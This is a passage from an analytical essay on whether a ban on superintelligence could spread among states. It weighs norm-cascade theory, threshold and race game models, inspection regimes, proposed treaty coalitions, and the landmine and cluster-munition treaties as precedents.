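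Dodge and Hochberg also assume that whoever builds the most advanced AI will be able to use it. China would gain nothing by cheating if Miotti is right that nobody could control superintelligence.

### Whether norm research looked only at easy cases

Sceptics can also question the evidence for the life-cycle model, which comes mostly from norms that spread. If norms spread only when states have little to lose by adopting them, the success stories would all be of that kind. Praise and imitation would then seem to work every time, even if neither had ever swayed a state with much to lose. This is selection bias, and adding more success stories would not correct it.

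Finnemore and Sikkink partly answer this argument with the laws of war, which they chose as a hard case. If norms matter in war, they should matter elsewhere too. To explain why temperance failed, they cite Keck and Sikkink, who argue that norms spread best if they promise legal equality or protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, especially when the chain from cause to harm is short. Suffrage and the abolition of slavery fit this description much better than temperance.

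That explanation is discouraging for a superintelligence ban. The feared catastrophe would cause bodily harm, but a long and disputed chain of events separates it from a training run. Campaigners against landmines, by contrast, could show photographs of people the mines had injured.

Choosing a hard case answers only part of the charge, because an army gives up so little by sparing enemy medics. A better test would look at wartime restraints that require a large military sacrifice, including some that failed. Jeffrey Legro's *Which Norms Matter?* (1997) does this by comparing submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians and the use of chemical weapons in the Second World War. By 1939 more than forty states, well over a third of those in the system, had accepted rules against sinking merchant ships without first making their crews safe. Germany, Britain and the United States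 all abandoned these rules during the war, while restraint on chemical weapons largely held. Legro found that the culture of each country's military organisations explained these outcomes better than the strength of the norms did.

The submarine rules weaken the case that wide adoption will bind the great powers, because they failed even though many states had adopted them, including the critical ones. Their failure doesn't prove that norms requiring large strategic sacrifices always fail, and a war for survival is a harsher test than peacetime competition. But given the selection problem, the model's successes are little evidence that such norms can spread.

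### When one state's cost stops a cascade

Finnemore and Sikkink could not say why norms tip. The sociologist Mark Granovetter had described one possible mechanism twenty years earlier, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his best-known example, each member of a crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window unprompted, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and the riot grows until it includes all 100. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but nobody would join. The two crowds are almost identical, but an observer would probably describe the first as a mob and the second as peaceful citizens with one troublemaker.

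The same reasoning applies to states. As a purely hypothetical example, suppose that abstaining from superintelligence has a strategic cost for each state, and that each earlier adopter supplies enough pressure or reassurance to offset one unit of that cost. A state abstains if the number of earlier adopters is at least equal to its cost. Eight states with costs of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7 will all adopt in turn. But if the second state's cost rises from 1 to 2, only the first state adopts, because every remaining state needs at least two predecessors. The average cost rises only from 3.5 to about 3.6.

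This could encourage campaigners, since a stalled norm may be close to spreading. If one of the two states with a cost of 2 were persuaded to join anyway, perhaps with aid or a security guarantee, all the others would follow.

Great-power rivals are harder to influence. If we add two to the example, and each would lose 40 units by stopping while the other continues, the eight adopters offset only 8 of those units, so neither rival stops. In principle 40 adopters would be enough, but that number depends on the example's invented units. Nobody has measured how much military advantage one government's disapproval can offset.

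Suppose next that a rival loses only 5 by stopping when the other rival also stops. If both have stopped, each has nine fellow adopters against a loss of 5, so neither has a reason to resume. If both are continuing, each would still lose 40 by stopping, with only eight fellow adopters. Both situations are stable, and because neither rival will stop alone, they must stop together. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

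The outcome is worse if one rival's restraint makes it easier for the other to win. Suppose the prize for continuing rises to 60 once the other rival has stopped. Then, even if both had stopped, each would do better by resuming, because having nine adopters offsets only a small part of the prize it would give up. Joint restraint is therefore unstable, and the rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma.

A cascade can therefore depend less on the number of adopters than on whether one state's restraint makes it easier or harder for the next state to hold back. When France gave women the vote, it did not become riskier for Belgium to do the same. With superintelligence, that effect depends on why the rival is racing. A government that races out of fear has less reason to continue once the other side stops, but one that races to win has more reason to continue.

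*Please Don't Win the AI Race*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that credible American restraint would remove China's "existential incentive" to speed up. But it also expects China to face a choice between a moratorium and nuclear war, so it relies on threat as well as reassurance. Dodge and Hochberg, by contrast, expect the Chinese government to use any American pause to get ahead. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) deny that the contest is a race or worth running. If they are right, both sides would lose less by stopping than they suppose. But governments act on what they think they would lose, and both seem to think they would lose a lot.

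Mistrust can also undermine a sincere offer. The Chinese experts Qi interviewed saw American calls to slow down as another way of containing China and preserving American dominance. Dodge and Hochberg suspect a similar motive behind Chinese proposals for regulation. If each government sees the other's restraint as a manoeuvre, restraint by one will do little to make it easier for any other to follow.

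### Going first in the laboratory

Going first can be difficult even when everyone would benefit from the change. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) tested this in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*. They put participants into groups and gradually changed members' preferences until an established norm harmed them. A member who abandoned the norm would gain from the better option but be penalized for differing from the others.

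A threshold model correctly predicted in 96 percent of cases whether a group would abandon the harmful norm. Many groups stayed stuck with it. Even groups that chose their own penalty for nonconformity got stuck, because they set it too high. Most groups changed when the researchers helped members reach a common understanding of the benefits. The people who moved first tended to tolerate risk and dislike conformity more than others did.

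The result about common understanding supports the campaigners, since FLI organised its Statement partly to create common knowledge. But the experiment resembles the assurance game, in which everyone prefers the outcome where all have changed. Participants who moved early lost some money, but nobody gained power over them, and no group had two members whose choices mattered far more than everyone else's. States can negotiate and inspect one another before they move, which should make coordination easier than it was in the experiment. The experiment is therefore good evidence that fear of going first can block a change that everyone wants, but it isn't evidence about whether two rivals would keep a ban that each could gain by breaking.

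### How long a leader could wait

The states in the worked example are short-sighted, because they look only at who has already adopted. In the assurance game, a more farsighted rival could stop first if it was confident that the other would follow, and it would bear the loss of 40 only until the other did. How long it could safely wait depends on how fast the other side is catching up.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this as a contest between a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up methods that the leader has developed, which Gan calls diffusion. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it slows down as it gets closer. In the simplest version of the model the catch-up time is

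*T* = (1/*δ*) ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

where *G* is the gap in capability when the leader halts, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, and *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. A follower that learned nothing from the leader would make up a six-month lead in six months, about the time that Scher and colleagues allowed a Chinese company after an American pause. Gan's main case uses twelve months. That figure is an assumption, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and it implies that diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

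On these assumptions, a leader can hold back more than the sceptics suggest. It could cut the share of its computing power that goes to capability research from 50 percent to slightly under 1 percent and still not be overtaken, because the follower's research is so slow. A twelve-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, lowers the modelled chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 29 percent. A joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27 percent. If the leader pauses for much longer, the follower overtakes it. These risk figures also assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both programmes, for example through some defensive intervention. Without that assumption, even a two-year joint pause leaves the chance of catastrophe at 79 percent.

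Some kinds of restraint can increase the risk. Gan also models a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. The rule makes development safer when the leader has no rival, but when the follower is racing, it raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 97 percent. The rule slows the leader late in development, when systems are most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up. This is a more precise version of AEI's worry, and it applies to domestic safety rules as well as bans.

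Growth in computing power creates a further problem if both countries pause, because it shortens the time the leader has to detect cheating and respond. The gap in capability stays the same, but both countries keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. It would need 8.6 months if it resumed after one year and 5.7 months if it resumed after two.

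Gan's assumed payoffs make this a prisoner's dilemma. In the model's units, a country gives up 0.4 by stopping while its rival races and 0.7 by stopping when its rival has stopped, so one side's restraint makes cheating more tempting for the other. Without monitoring, both race. With monitoring, a country that cheats may be caught in time for its rival to restart, and a chance of about 32 percent is enough to remove the incentive to cheat. Joint restraint then becomes stable, although a race remains stable too. Inspection can thus turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, which no number of early movers did in the worked example. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) makes the same point without the mathematics, arguing that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained, so a pact needs shared warning signs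 and enforceable brakes more than it needs trust.

Inspection has to become more intensive as the time to respond shrinks. After about 19 months in Gan's main example, it costs more than either country gains from cooperating. Halving the cost of inspection extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, and doubling it prevents any agreement from the start. Countries that are nearly equal have even less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for any agreement at the original cost of inspection.

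All these dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. The model also counts only the resources spent on inspection. Coe and Vaynman, whose work Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a state's security, which would make inspection a greater burden than the model assumes. On the other hand, Gan's calculation treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, and it might not be. In the same calibration, a follower that secretly passes a leader paused for three years still loses the longer contest, because the leader restarts on schedule and finishes first. Being overtaken is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, as the sceptics believe it can.

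If they are right about that, the United States could not ban superintelligence and then wait for the norm to spread to China. On Gan's main assumptions, a rival that had not adopted a ban would catch up in about a year, and norms have usually taken far longer than that to spread.

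## The case that interest and pressure, not imitation, would spread restraint

On a third view, governments may hold back from building superintelligence because they come to fear the technology, or because other states make it too expensive to continue. Restraint could then spread widely even among states that care little about what other states think of them.

Coercion is hard to separate from a norm cascade, because socialisation in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense includes sanctions as well as praise. But in their account, a sanction supports a judgement that a state has behaved badly, and it works partly because the state wants to restore its reputation. Coercion works only through the harm the penalty does. If the penalties ended, a government that had accepted the norm would probably keep its ban, while one that had only yielded to pressure would start building again. A government that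 had stopped out of fear would hold back for as long as it believed in the danger.

### A game in which fear makes states stop

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the argument from fear as a game in which two states, a leader and a laggard, each choose once between pausing and racing. Two of the paper's seven authors, Aguirre and Uuk, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which is part of the campaign for a ban. In the game, racing is faster because the state skips safety work, but a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which would be a catastrophe for both countries. The model assumes no such risk if the winner paused.

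Four variables shape the choice. The capability gap, *Δ*, is the leader's advantage in things like computing power and research. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The harm from losing control, *C*, is measured on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. It can be higher than 1 because extinction could be far worse than losing a race. Uncertainty, *σ*, is about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The higher it is, the less a lead or a burst of speed improves a state's chance of winning.

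The laggard will join a leader's pause only if

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*)) × *P* − 1

where *P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*Δ*/*σ*)) is the leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. The first term sets the prize against the 15 percent risk, and the second measures how much hurrying helps. *P* is there because a laggard that expects to lose a careful contest has the most to gain by hurrying.

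If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), the uncertainty is 0.1 and the gap is 0.2, the leader would win an even contest 88 percent of the time. The laggard's threshold is then 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.881 − 1, or 3.56, so it pauses only if it thinks losing control is at least 3.56 times as bad as a safe win is good. A similar formula gives the leader a threshold of only 1.35 for pausing while the laggard races, because a state that will probably win anyway has less reason to gamble.

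Roussel and colleagues sort the possible results into four "worlds". With the same settings, their formulas give the following ranges for *C*:

| Outcome | What the states do | Rivals level | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.59 | Below 1.35 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | 1.59 to 8.86 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, laggard races | Does not occur | 1.35 to 3.56 |
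| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.86 | Above 3.56 |

In Preemption, an early mover loses ground and its rival races anyway. In Safe Harmony, a state loses nothing by going first, but its move doesn't influence the other state, since both would have paused regardless. Trust is the assurance game again, so a credible first move can lead the rival to follow. An early mover matters most in Trust, but this outcome requires rivals that are nearly level. With these settings, it disappears once the gap between them exceeds about 0.13.

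Subversion is the difficult case for anyone who hopes that an American ban would bring in China. Suppose both governments put *C* at 3 and the gap is still 0.2. If the leader pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 percent to 38 percent, and its expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.15. The laggard therefore races, although the leader has set an example and both agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. Even so, the leader does better by pausing (0.45) than by racing (0.30), and its pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15 percent to just under 6 percent.

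The laggard gains little from racing, however, so a penalty worth a little over 0.03, about 3 percent of the value of winning, would be enough to make it pause. If both governments put *C* at 1.5, the penalty would have to be nearly four times as large. Even 3 percent of the value of world supremacy is a lot to take from a major power, but the result suggests how the two parts of this view could fit together, with fear stopping the leader and pressure stopping the laggard.

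A credible promise from the leader to share the benefits could also work. If it reduced the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7, the laggard's threshold would fall from 3.56 to 2.19, with no change in the laggard's view of the danger.

### How much rests on the assumptions

Roussel and colleagues chose the 15 percent figure based on surveys in which the median estimate for human extinction is often around 5 percent, while between 38 and 51 percent of researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes about that bad. The game treats a pause as perfectly safe, but these surveys measure how dangerous experts think advanced AI is, not how much of that danger a pause would remove.

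The same number also determines how much speed a state gains by racing. If racing brought the same speed at a 5 percent risk, the laggard's threshold would rise from 3.56 to about 12.7. A government that trusts its own engineers could reasonably look at this game and decide to race.

"Pausing" also means something weaker here than a ban. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely. The state that is behind still expects to lose 88 percent of the time, so it is tempted to break the pause. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, uses a game in which nothing happens if neither side builds. If one state stops, the other does better to stop too when the chance of losing control is greater than *w*/(*w* + *d*), where *w* is how good winning would be and *d* is how bad the catastrophe would be. If the catastrophe is nine times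 as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent.

This threshold is the same for both states, whoever is ahead, so a laggard has no more reason to cheat than a leader. A complete ban might therefore hold where a careful slowdown would fail. Each side would still need to be sure that the other had stopped, which the post describes as the hard part.

Two models from RAND, an American research organisation, point in a similar direction. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also assume that exactly one country will build the technology. They find that cooperation becomes more stable when governments think the downsides of accelerating outweigh the advantage of being first, though governments may still race even then. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks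 that accumulate over time and concludes that they could create conditions for cooperation. The agreement between these models is less impressive than it looks, because all of them let governments weigh a prize against a danger, and a large enough danger will almost always outweigh the prize.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model simplifies the race. They expect that adding more states would leave less room for a pause. Each state chooses only once, so the leading state cannot stop for a year and see what its rival does. The contest also ends with the first superintelligence, although the loser might go on to build its own. The model treats each government as a single actor, whereas an American president also has to consider elections.

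The most important simplification is probably that both states put the same value on *C*. Suppose they are equally capable, but one puts *C*, the harm from losing control, at 10 and the other puts it at 1. The first will pause and the second will race, whatever the other does. A campaign that convinced Washington but not Beijing, or the reverse, could produce the one-sided restraint that sceptics warn about.

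Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments began to set up in 2023. Concern has grown, but their evidence also includes President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. An election can change what a government believes about a risk, or at least what it is prepared to do about it. Most of the measures they cite concern testing and research, which a state can support while racing to build superintelligence.

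### Pressure from a rival and from middle powers

Governments that do not fear superintelligence enough to show restraint might still fear how a rival would react to it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, sets out this argument in three steps: China expects that an American superintelligence would leave it almost powerless, so it sabotages the American project or threatens to, and the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Supporters call this "mutual assured AI malfunction".

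Neither government has to think that building superintelligence is wrong, so no norm is involved. The result would not be a ban, though. In the version IAPS describes, the safest likely path is for the two powers to increase their capabilities slowly and together, with the threat of sabotage still in place.

ControlAI and Conjecture, another AI safety organisation, proposed in 2025 that middle powers should apply the pressure instead. These are countries that cannot win the race or make a superpower stop by acting alone. The two organisations think such countries may otherwise fall back on a "Vassal's Wager", allying with a superpower and hoping it respects their sovereignty after it wins. The wager also depends on the superpower keeping control of its AI, which its allies can do little to ensure. The organisations argue that most middle powers would be better off joining forces to prevent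 anyone from building superintelligence.

The proposed agreement would take effect once its signatories represented at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. Members would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. A state that pursued dangerous research outside the agreed inspections would face tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally full economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence by arguing that the research was equivalent to an armed attack.

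Members would take each step together, so a superpower would know in advance which research led to which penalty, and any retaliation would fall on the whole group. The drafters expect the pressure to grow with membership. Eventually each superpower might see that it could badly weaken the other by joining first, and the last holdout would face the rest of the world alone.

Unlike the 20 percent trigger, the one-third rule counts every state equally, so Tuvalu matters as much as India. The 65 least populous members of the United Nations would satisfy it with less than 2 percent of the world's people. The European Union's members and India total only 28 states, but they would roughly meet both of the coalition's conditions.

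The two numbers also have different purposes. One third is an estimate of when past norms began to spread on their own. The 20 percent trigger is a contract term that protects early signatories from having to meet their obligations before they have any leverage. In terms of the threshold model, nobody has to act first. The Paris climate agreement had a similar condition, taking effect only after at least 55 parties producing at least 55 percent of global emissions had joined.

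But nobody has shown that 20 percent would be enough. The drafters chose a level they thought high enough to put real pressure on a superpower and low enough to reach without a superpower as a member. Size is also a crude measure of leverage over AI, because a coalition that includes the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could do more to restrict the supply of advanced chips than a much richer one without them.

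One objection is that superpowers can pressure members one at a time, even if the group has firmly promised to act together. Washington, for example, has pressed the Dutch government since 2019 to restrict ASML's exports to China, as the blogger guywj notes in *The Long Peace That Isn’t*. Malaysia pulled out of a China-backed AI project in 2025 after American pressure during trade talks. The Dutch case also shows that a middle power can hold something a superpower badly wants to control, but so far Washington has been more successful at directing its use than the Dutch have been at using it as leverage.

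The drafters agreed that this was a good point and said they had not had time to address it in the first version. They suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect, but put more weight on conviction. They thought a leader would be hard to tempt into defecting if he expected an American superintelligence to end his country's independence even in the best case. They also conceded that a superpower that believes it is close to superintelligence might endure even total economic isolation. In that case, they hoped sanctions would slow the programme while middle powers prepared to use force.

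In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht considers the plan honest about what stopping the superpowers would take, but politically impossible. It has "no off-ramps", it rewards members that defect, and it would require overstretched governments to put a global mission ahead of their national interest. Yet Leicht expects that middle powers might try to halt AI development if it harmed their economies enough, even though using their hold over the chip supply chain would be "economically suicidal". Anger over lost jobs and revenue might therefore produce such a coalition before many of its members worried about extinction.

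The research organisation Forethought advises middle powers to follow a rival strategy: secure access to frontier AI, build complementary industries such as robots and semiconductors, and then try to ensure that a superintelligence would refuse to crush them. A government that thought it could achieve this would have little reason to risk a confrontation with the United States.

### Starting with Washington and Beijing

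MIRI's draft agreement avoids the problem of weak states coercing strong ones by starting with the two strongest. Scher and colleagues would give control to an executive council with the United States and China as its first members. The council could amend the agreement by consensus, without the other parties' consent. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft from If Anyone Builds It, has a council of 15, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. The smaller council could act faster, but other states would have less say over the rules they had to obey.

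Other countries would join because of both rewards and penalties. MIRI proposes to give members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses, with technical help for poorer states. Outsiders would lose access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and members would ban imports of outsiders' AI services. As outsiders' existing chips wore out, they would struggle to replace them without American, Dutch, Taiwanese or Korean suppliers. This is also coercion, but it is much more plausible than the middle-power version because the strongest states would be applying it to weaker ones.

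Nobody could put the same pressure on the two strongest countries, China and the United States. Inspecting a suspected secret site would need consensus on the council, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft makes up for this by letting each run its own verification programme, with full access to the information the agreement collects. Each would also face the threat that the other might act alone if it discovered cheating. Pressure can keep the two countries compliant to some extent, but they would have to join because they wanted to.

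MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) explains why rival states might join the agreement by comparing it to wartime alliances between enemies: Athens and Sparta against Persia, the Western Allies and the Soviet Union against Germany, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists against Japan. In each case, the partners feared a third party more than they feared each other, though they had not come to share values.

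The comparison shows that bitter rivals can make great sacrifices to cooperate, but those rivals faced armies that had already attacked them or their neighbours. With superintelligence, governments would have to act on a disputed forecast. MIRI admits that the threat may not look clear yet, but expects it to become clearer. It also acknowledges that coalitions last only as long as the threat does. The Chinese civil war resumed soon after Japan's defeat. A halt to superintelligence might need to last for decades.

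MIRI considers it plausible that one of the two powers would be fairly confident that building superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other would have only enough doubt to hesitate. In Roussel and colleagues' game, that difference in belief could be enough to make the less worried side race. MIRI would have to rely on verification and the threat of sabotage to hold that side to the agreement.

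Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route as a hypothetical scenario. The United States and China would first promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then exchange confidential information every year about their most consequential systems and give notice of large training runs. Binding limits would come later, and the two countries would test ways to verify them before extending the system to others. Each step would require little of either country and might build some trust. But Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring gets harder while governments wait.

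Leaving would be much harder than joining. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other members could still act against it if it later tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that such barriers can fail, as they did when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

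### Where norms still matter

Both designs depend on governments sharing the belief that superintelligence is dangerous. This is a factual belief, so a state can hold it without thinking that building superintelligence is improper. But few governments can judge the evidence alone, and the rest will look to what better-informed governments do. If the United States gave up its lead because it feared losing control, other states would learn something about how seriously its experts took the risk. An early mover could influence them in this way even if none of them cared about its approval. They would learn much less from a ban in a country that had no prospect of building superintelligence.

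Norms also matter for penalties. A sanction works better if third countries help enforce it, and they are more likely to help if they think the target has broken a fair rule. Chinese experts already regard American calls for restraint as containment, so export controls in the name of safety would meet the same suspicion unless they also applied to American companies. The middle-power coalition has an advantage here because few people could accuse it of protecting its own lead.

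Legitimacy matters even more if states resort to force. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow members to sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb its facilities as a last resort, normally after sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. MIRI presents the agreement as a way to avoid military conflict by giving states alternatives. An attacker would have to publish its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not use the operation to take territory or force regime change, and the council would review whether its action was necessary and proportionate. Other members would agree not to retaliate.

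These rules are meant to make an air strike count as enforcement, but a non-member whose data centre was destroyed would not have agreed to them. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and both designs stretch it to cover research that has not yet harmed anyone. Other governments would accept that only if they already believed that building superintelligence wronged every state. Without that norm, they would probably treat the strike as aggression and might side with the country that was attacked.

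## Whether a ban can spread and last without the great powers: landmines and cluster munitions

The United States, Russia and China all stayed out of the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines, yet most other states joined it. Campaigners who expect little from the United States or China therefore have an obvious precedent for starting a superintelligence ban without them. The treaty's later history is less encouraging, because five European countries near Russia have left it since December 2025 and Ukraine claims to have suspended it.

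### From six organisations to 122 signatures

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) began in 1992 as an alliance of six non-governmental organisations that wanted armies to give up the weapon entirely. Governments discussed mines under a UN convention on conventional weapons whose members decided by consensus, so any state that relied on mines could block a ban. The talks ended in May 1996 with only modest new limits.

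By then some governments had acted alone. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, and two years later President Clinton called for their eventual elimination. Belgium passed the first national ban in March 1995. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa. He ended the conference by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a treaty (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026), although they had not yet agreed on a text.

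Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point in May 1997, when about 60 states, roughly a third of the total, supported a ban on landmines. By the end of June, 97 states had signed a declaration in Brussels backing one. But 50 states had already come to Ottawa the previous autumn, and every government knew it would have to decide by December, the deadline Canada had set. That deadline could have produced much the same rise in support without a tipping point.

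Britain and France are Finnemore and Sikkink's critical states here, because both produced mines. Both came to support a ban in mid-1997, soon after elections had brought the left to power, so domestic politics influenced the timing. The United States never supported the ban, and at the final negotiations in Oslo that September it asked for an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay and a right to withdraw if its supreme interests were at stake. The conference could adopt a text by a two-thirds majority, so the United States had no veto, and it did not get what it wanted.

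Representatives of 122 states signed the landmine treaty on 3 and 4 December 1997, and Canada was one of very few that also ratified it then. Finnemore and Sikkink mistakenly write that 124 states ratified it that month. The treaty needed forty ratifications to take effect and did not get the fortieth until September 1998, so it entered into force in March 1999. That was still the fastest start for any multilateral arms treaty. But signing was much easier than accepting the obligations, and some governments waited a long time to ratify. Poland, for example, signed in 1997 and ratified in 2012.

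### Putting the burden of proof on governments

Armies had used mines routinely for most of the century, yet within about five years dozens of governments came to find them unacceptable. Richard Price, in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), explains this change by the campaigners' methods. They first turned an ordinary weapon into an issue, using figures on the harm and testimony from surgeons and deminers. A common estimate that more than 100 million mines lay in the ground was probably too high, and by 1998 the US State Department had cut its own estimate to between 60 and 70 million. Campaigners also built close ties with sympathetic officials, some of whom included them in national delegations.

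Price calls the next method grafting. Campaigners attached the ban to rules that governments already accepted, above all the rule that armies must distinguish soldiers from civilians. A mine explodes under whoever steps on it, so a government that wanted to keep mines had to explain how they were compatible with a principle it had endorsed for decades.

The campaigners also reversed the burden of proof by asking governments to say publicly why they needed mines. The Red Cross commissioned a study of 26 conflicts, which found that mines had rarely made much military difference. Fifteen retired American commanders told Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible. They included Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War.

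This last point makes the landmine case harder to use as evidence for the life-cycle model. If the study was right, states gave up very little by banning mines, and stigma had to overcome only a weak interest in keeping them. Price's account explains well how campaigners changed what governments considered proper, but it cannot show whether the same methods would have worked on a weapon that generals thought they needed.

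### Why great-power opposition may have helped

Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, argues that a norm can take off because great powers oppose it. People usually assume that norms spread either because great powers support them or despite their opposition. Her cases are the landmine treaty and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans bombs and shells that scatter many smaller bomblets. Some bomblets fail to explode and then act much like mines.

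With the great powers outside or in a minority, smaller states could write a complete ban instead of bargaining over exceptions. Leading the effort also gave countries like Canada and Norway a standing they could not have gained by following Washington. Petrova finds that ambition to lead and praise from campaigners drove the early cascade more than imitating peers and shaming laggards, which are central to Finnemore and Sikkink's account. She also thinks the cascade started earlier than their model implies, which fits the fact that 50 states were in Ottawa before any supposed threshold was reached.

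The cluster munitions ban followed the same route. Norway started the process in February 2007 after talks had stalled under the older convention, which works by consensus. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the text in Dublin, and 94 signed it that December. MAG, a British demining charity, says the landmine treaty inspired the ban. The great powers still had some influence on the text. American allies obtained a clause that lets members fight alongside countries that use cluster munitions.

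If Petrova is right, American and Chinese opposition need not stop other governments from starting to ban superintelligence. A country with no leading AI developer could earn praise for a ban immediately, and a group of such countries could adopt stricter terms than the United States would accept. But strict terms would achieve little as long as they applied only to countries that could not build superintelligence, and they might make it harder to bring the great powers in later. The United States, for example, never joined the Mine Ban Treaty after negotiators refused it an exception for Korea.

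### What changed in the countries that stayed out

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty must stop using, making and transferring mines at once, destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear mined land within ten, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

Some effects reached non-members too. Human Rights Watch (2024), a co-founder of the ICBL, credits the treaty with a fall in production and a virtual end to transfers. Stigma probably contributed, but exporters also had few customers left because more than 160 states had committed to never buying another mine.

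American behaviour changed the most. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States produced no new mines, led the world in funding mine clearance, and from the treaty's signing until 2024 used banned mines in only one isolated incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. It transferred none until late 2024, when President Biden sent some to Ukraine under what officials called a "limited exception". It is unclear how much of this the norm caused. American forces spent those years mostly fighting insurgents or much weaker armies and had little need for defensive minefields, and the US export ban predates the treaty.

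The restraint was also easy to reverse, because it was only policy. Obama limited American use to the Korean peninsula, Trump lifted the limits, and Biden restored them. On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy with no geographic limits. It lets field commanders decide when to use self-deactivating mines, which the treaty also bans.

Russia changed much less. It announced a moratorium on exporting some types of mine in 1994, but it used mines in Chechnya after the treaty entered into force and has used them on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022. It still appears to be making or developing new ones. China's record is harder to interpret. China has told researchers that it holds fewer than five million mines, while outsiders once estimated 110 million, but part of that difference could reflect a poor estimate rather than disarmament. China has not fought a major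 land war since the treaty, so its non-use is weak evidence of restraint.

India and Pakistan, two other holdouts, provide a clearer test. When war threatened between them in December 2001, both laid mines along their border on a scale the world had not seen for years, even though the treaty was nearly three years old and most states had joined it. Whatever stigma mines carried did not deter either government when it expected an invasion.

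Cluster munitions followed a similar pattern. In 2008 the United States promised to stop using the least reliable types by the end of 2018, but it dropped the promise in 2017. In 2023 it began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine. Russia has used them heavily in Syria and Ukraine.

### Russia's neighbours leave

Lithuania's parliament voted in 2024 to leave the cluster munitions convention, citing the threat from Russia. The withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025 and was the first by any state from a humanitarian arms treaty, according to SIPRI's *Conventional arms control and the regulation of inhumane weapons*. The other four countries that were about to leave the mine treaty had never joined the cluster munitions convention, so they could not leave it.

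That same month the Baltic and Polish ministers jointly recommended leaving the mine treaty, and in April Finland's prime minister also recommended leaving. According to SIPRI, the last two withdrawals took effect on 10 January 2026 for Poland and 20 February for Finland, but the United Nations' official notices, *Finland* (2025) and *Poland* (2025), give 10 January for Finland and 20 February for Poland.

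| State | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

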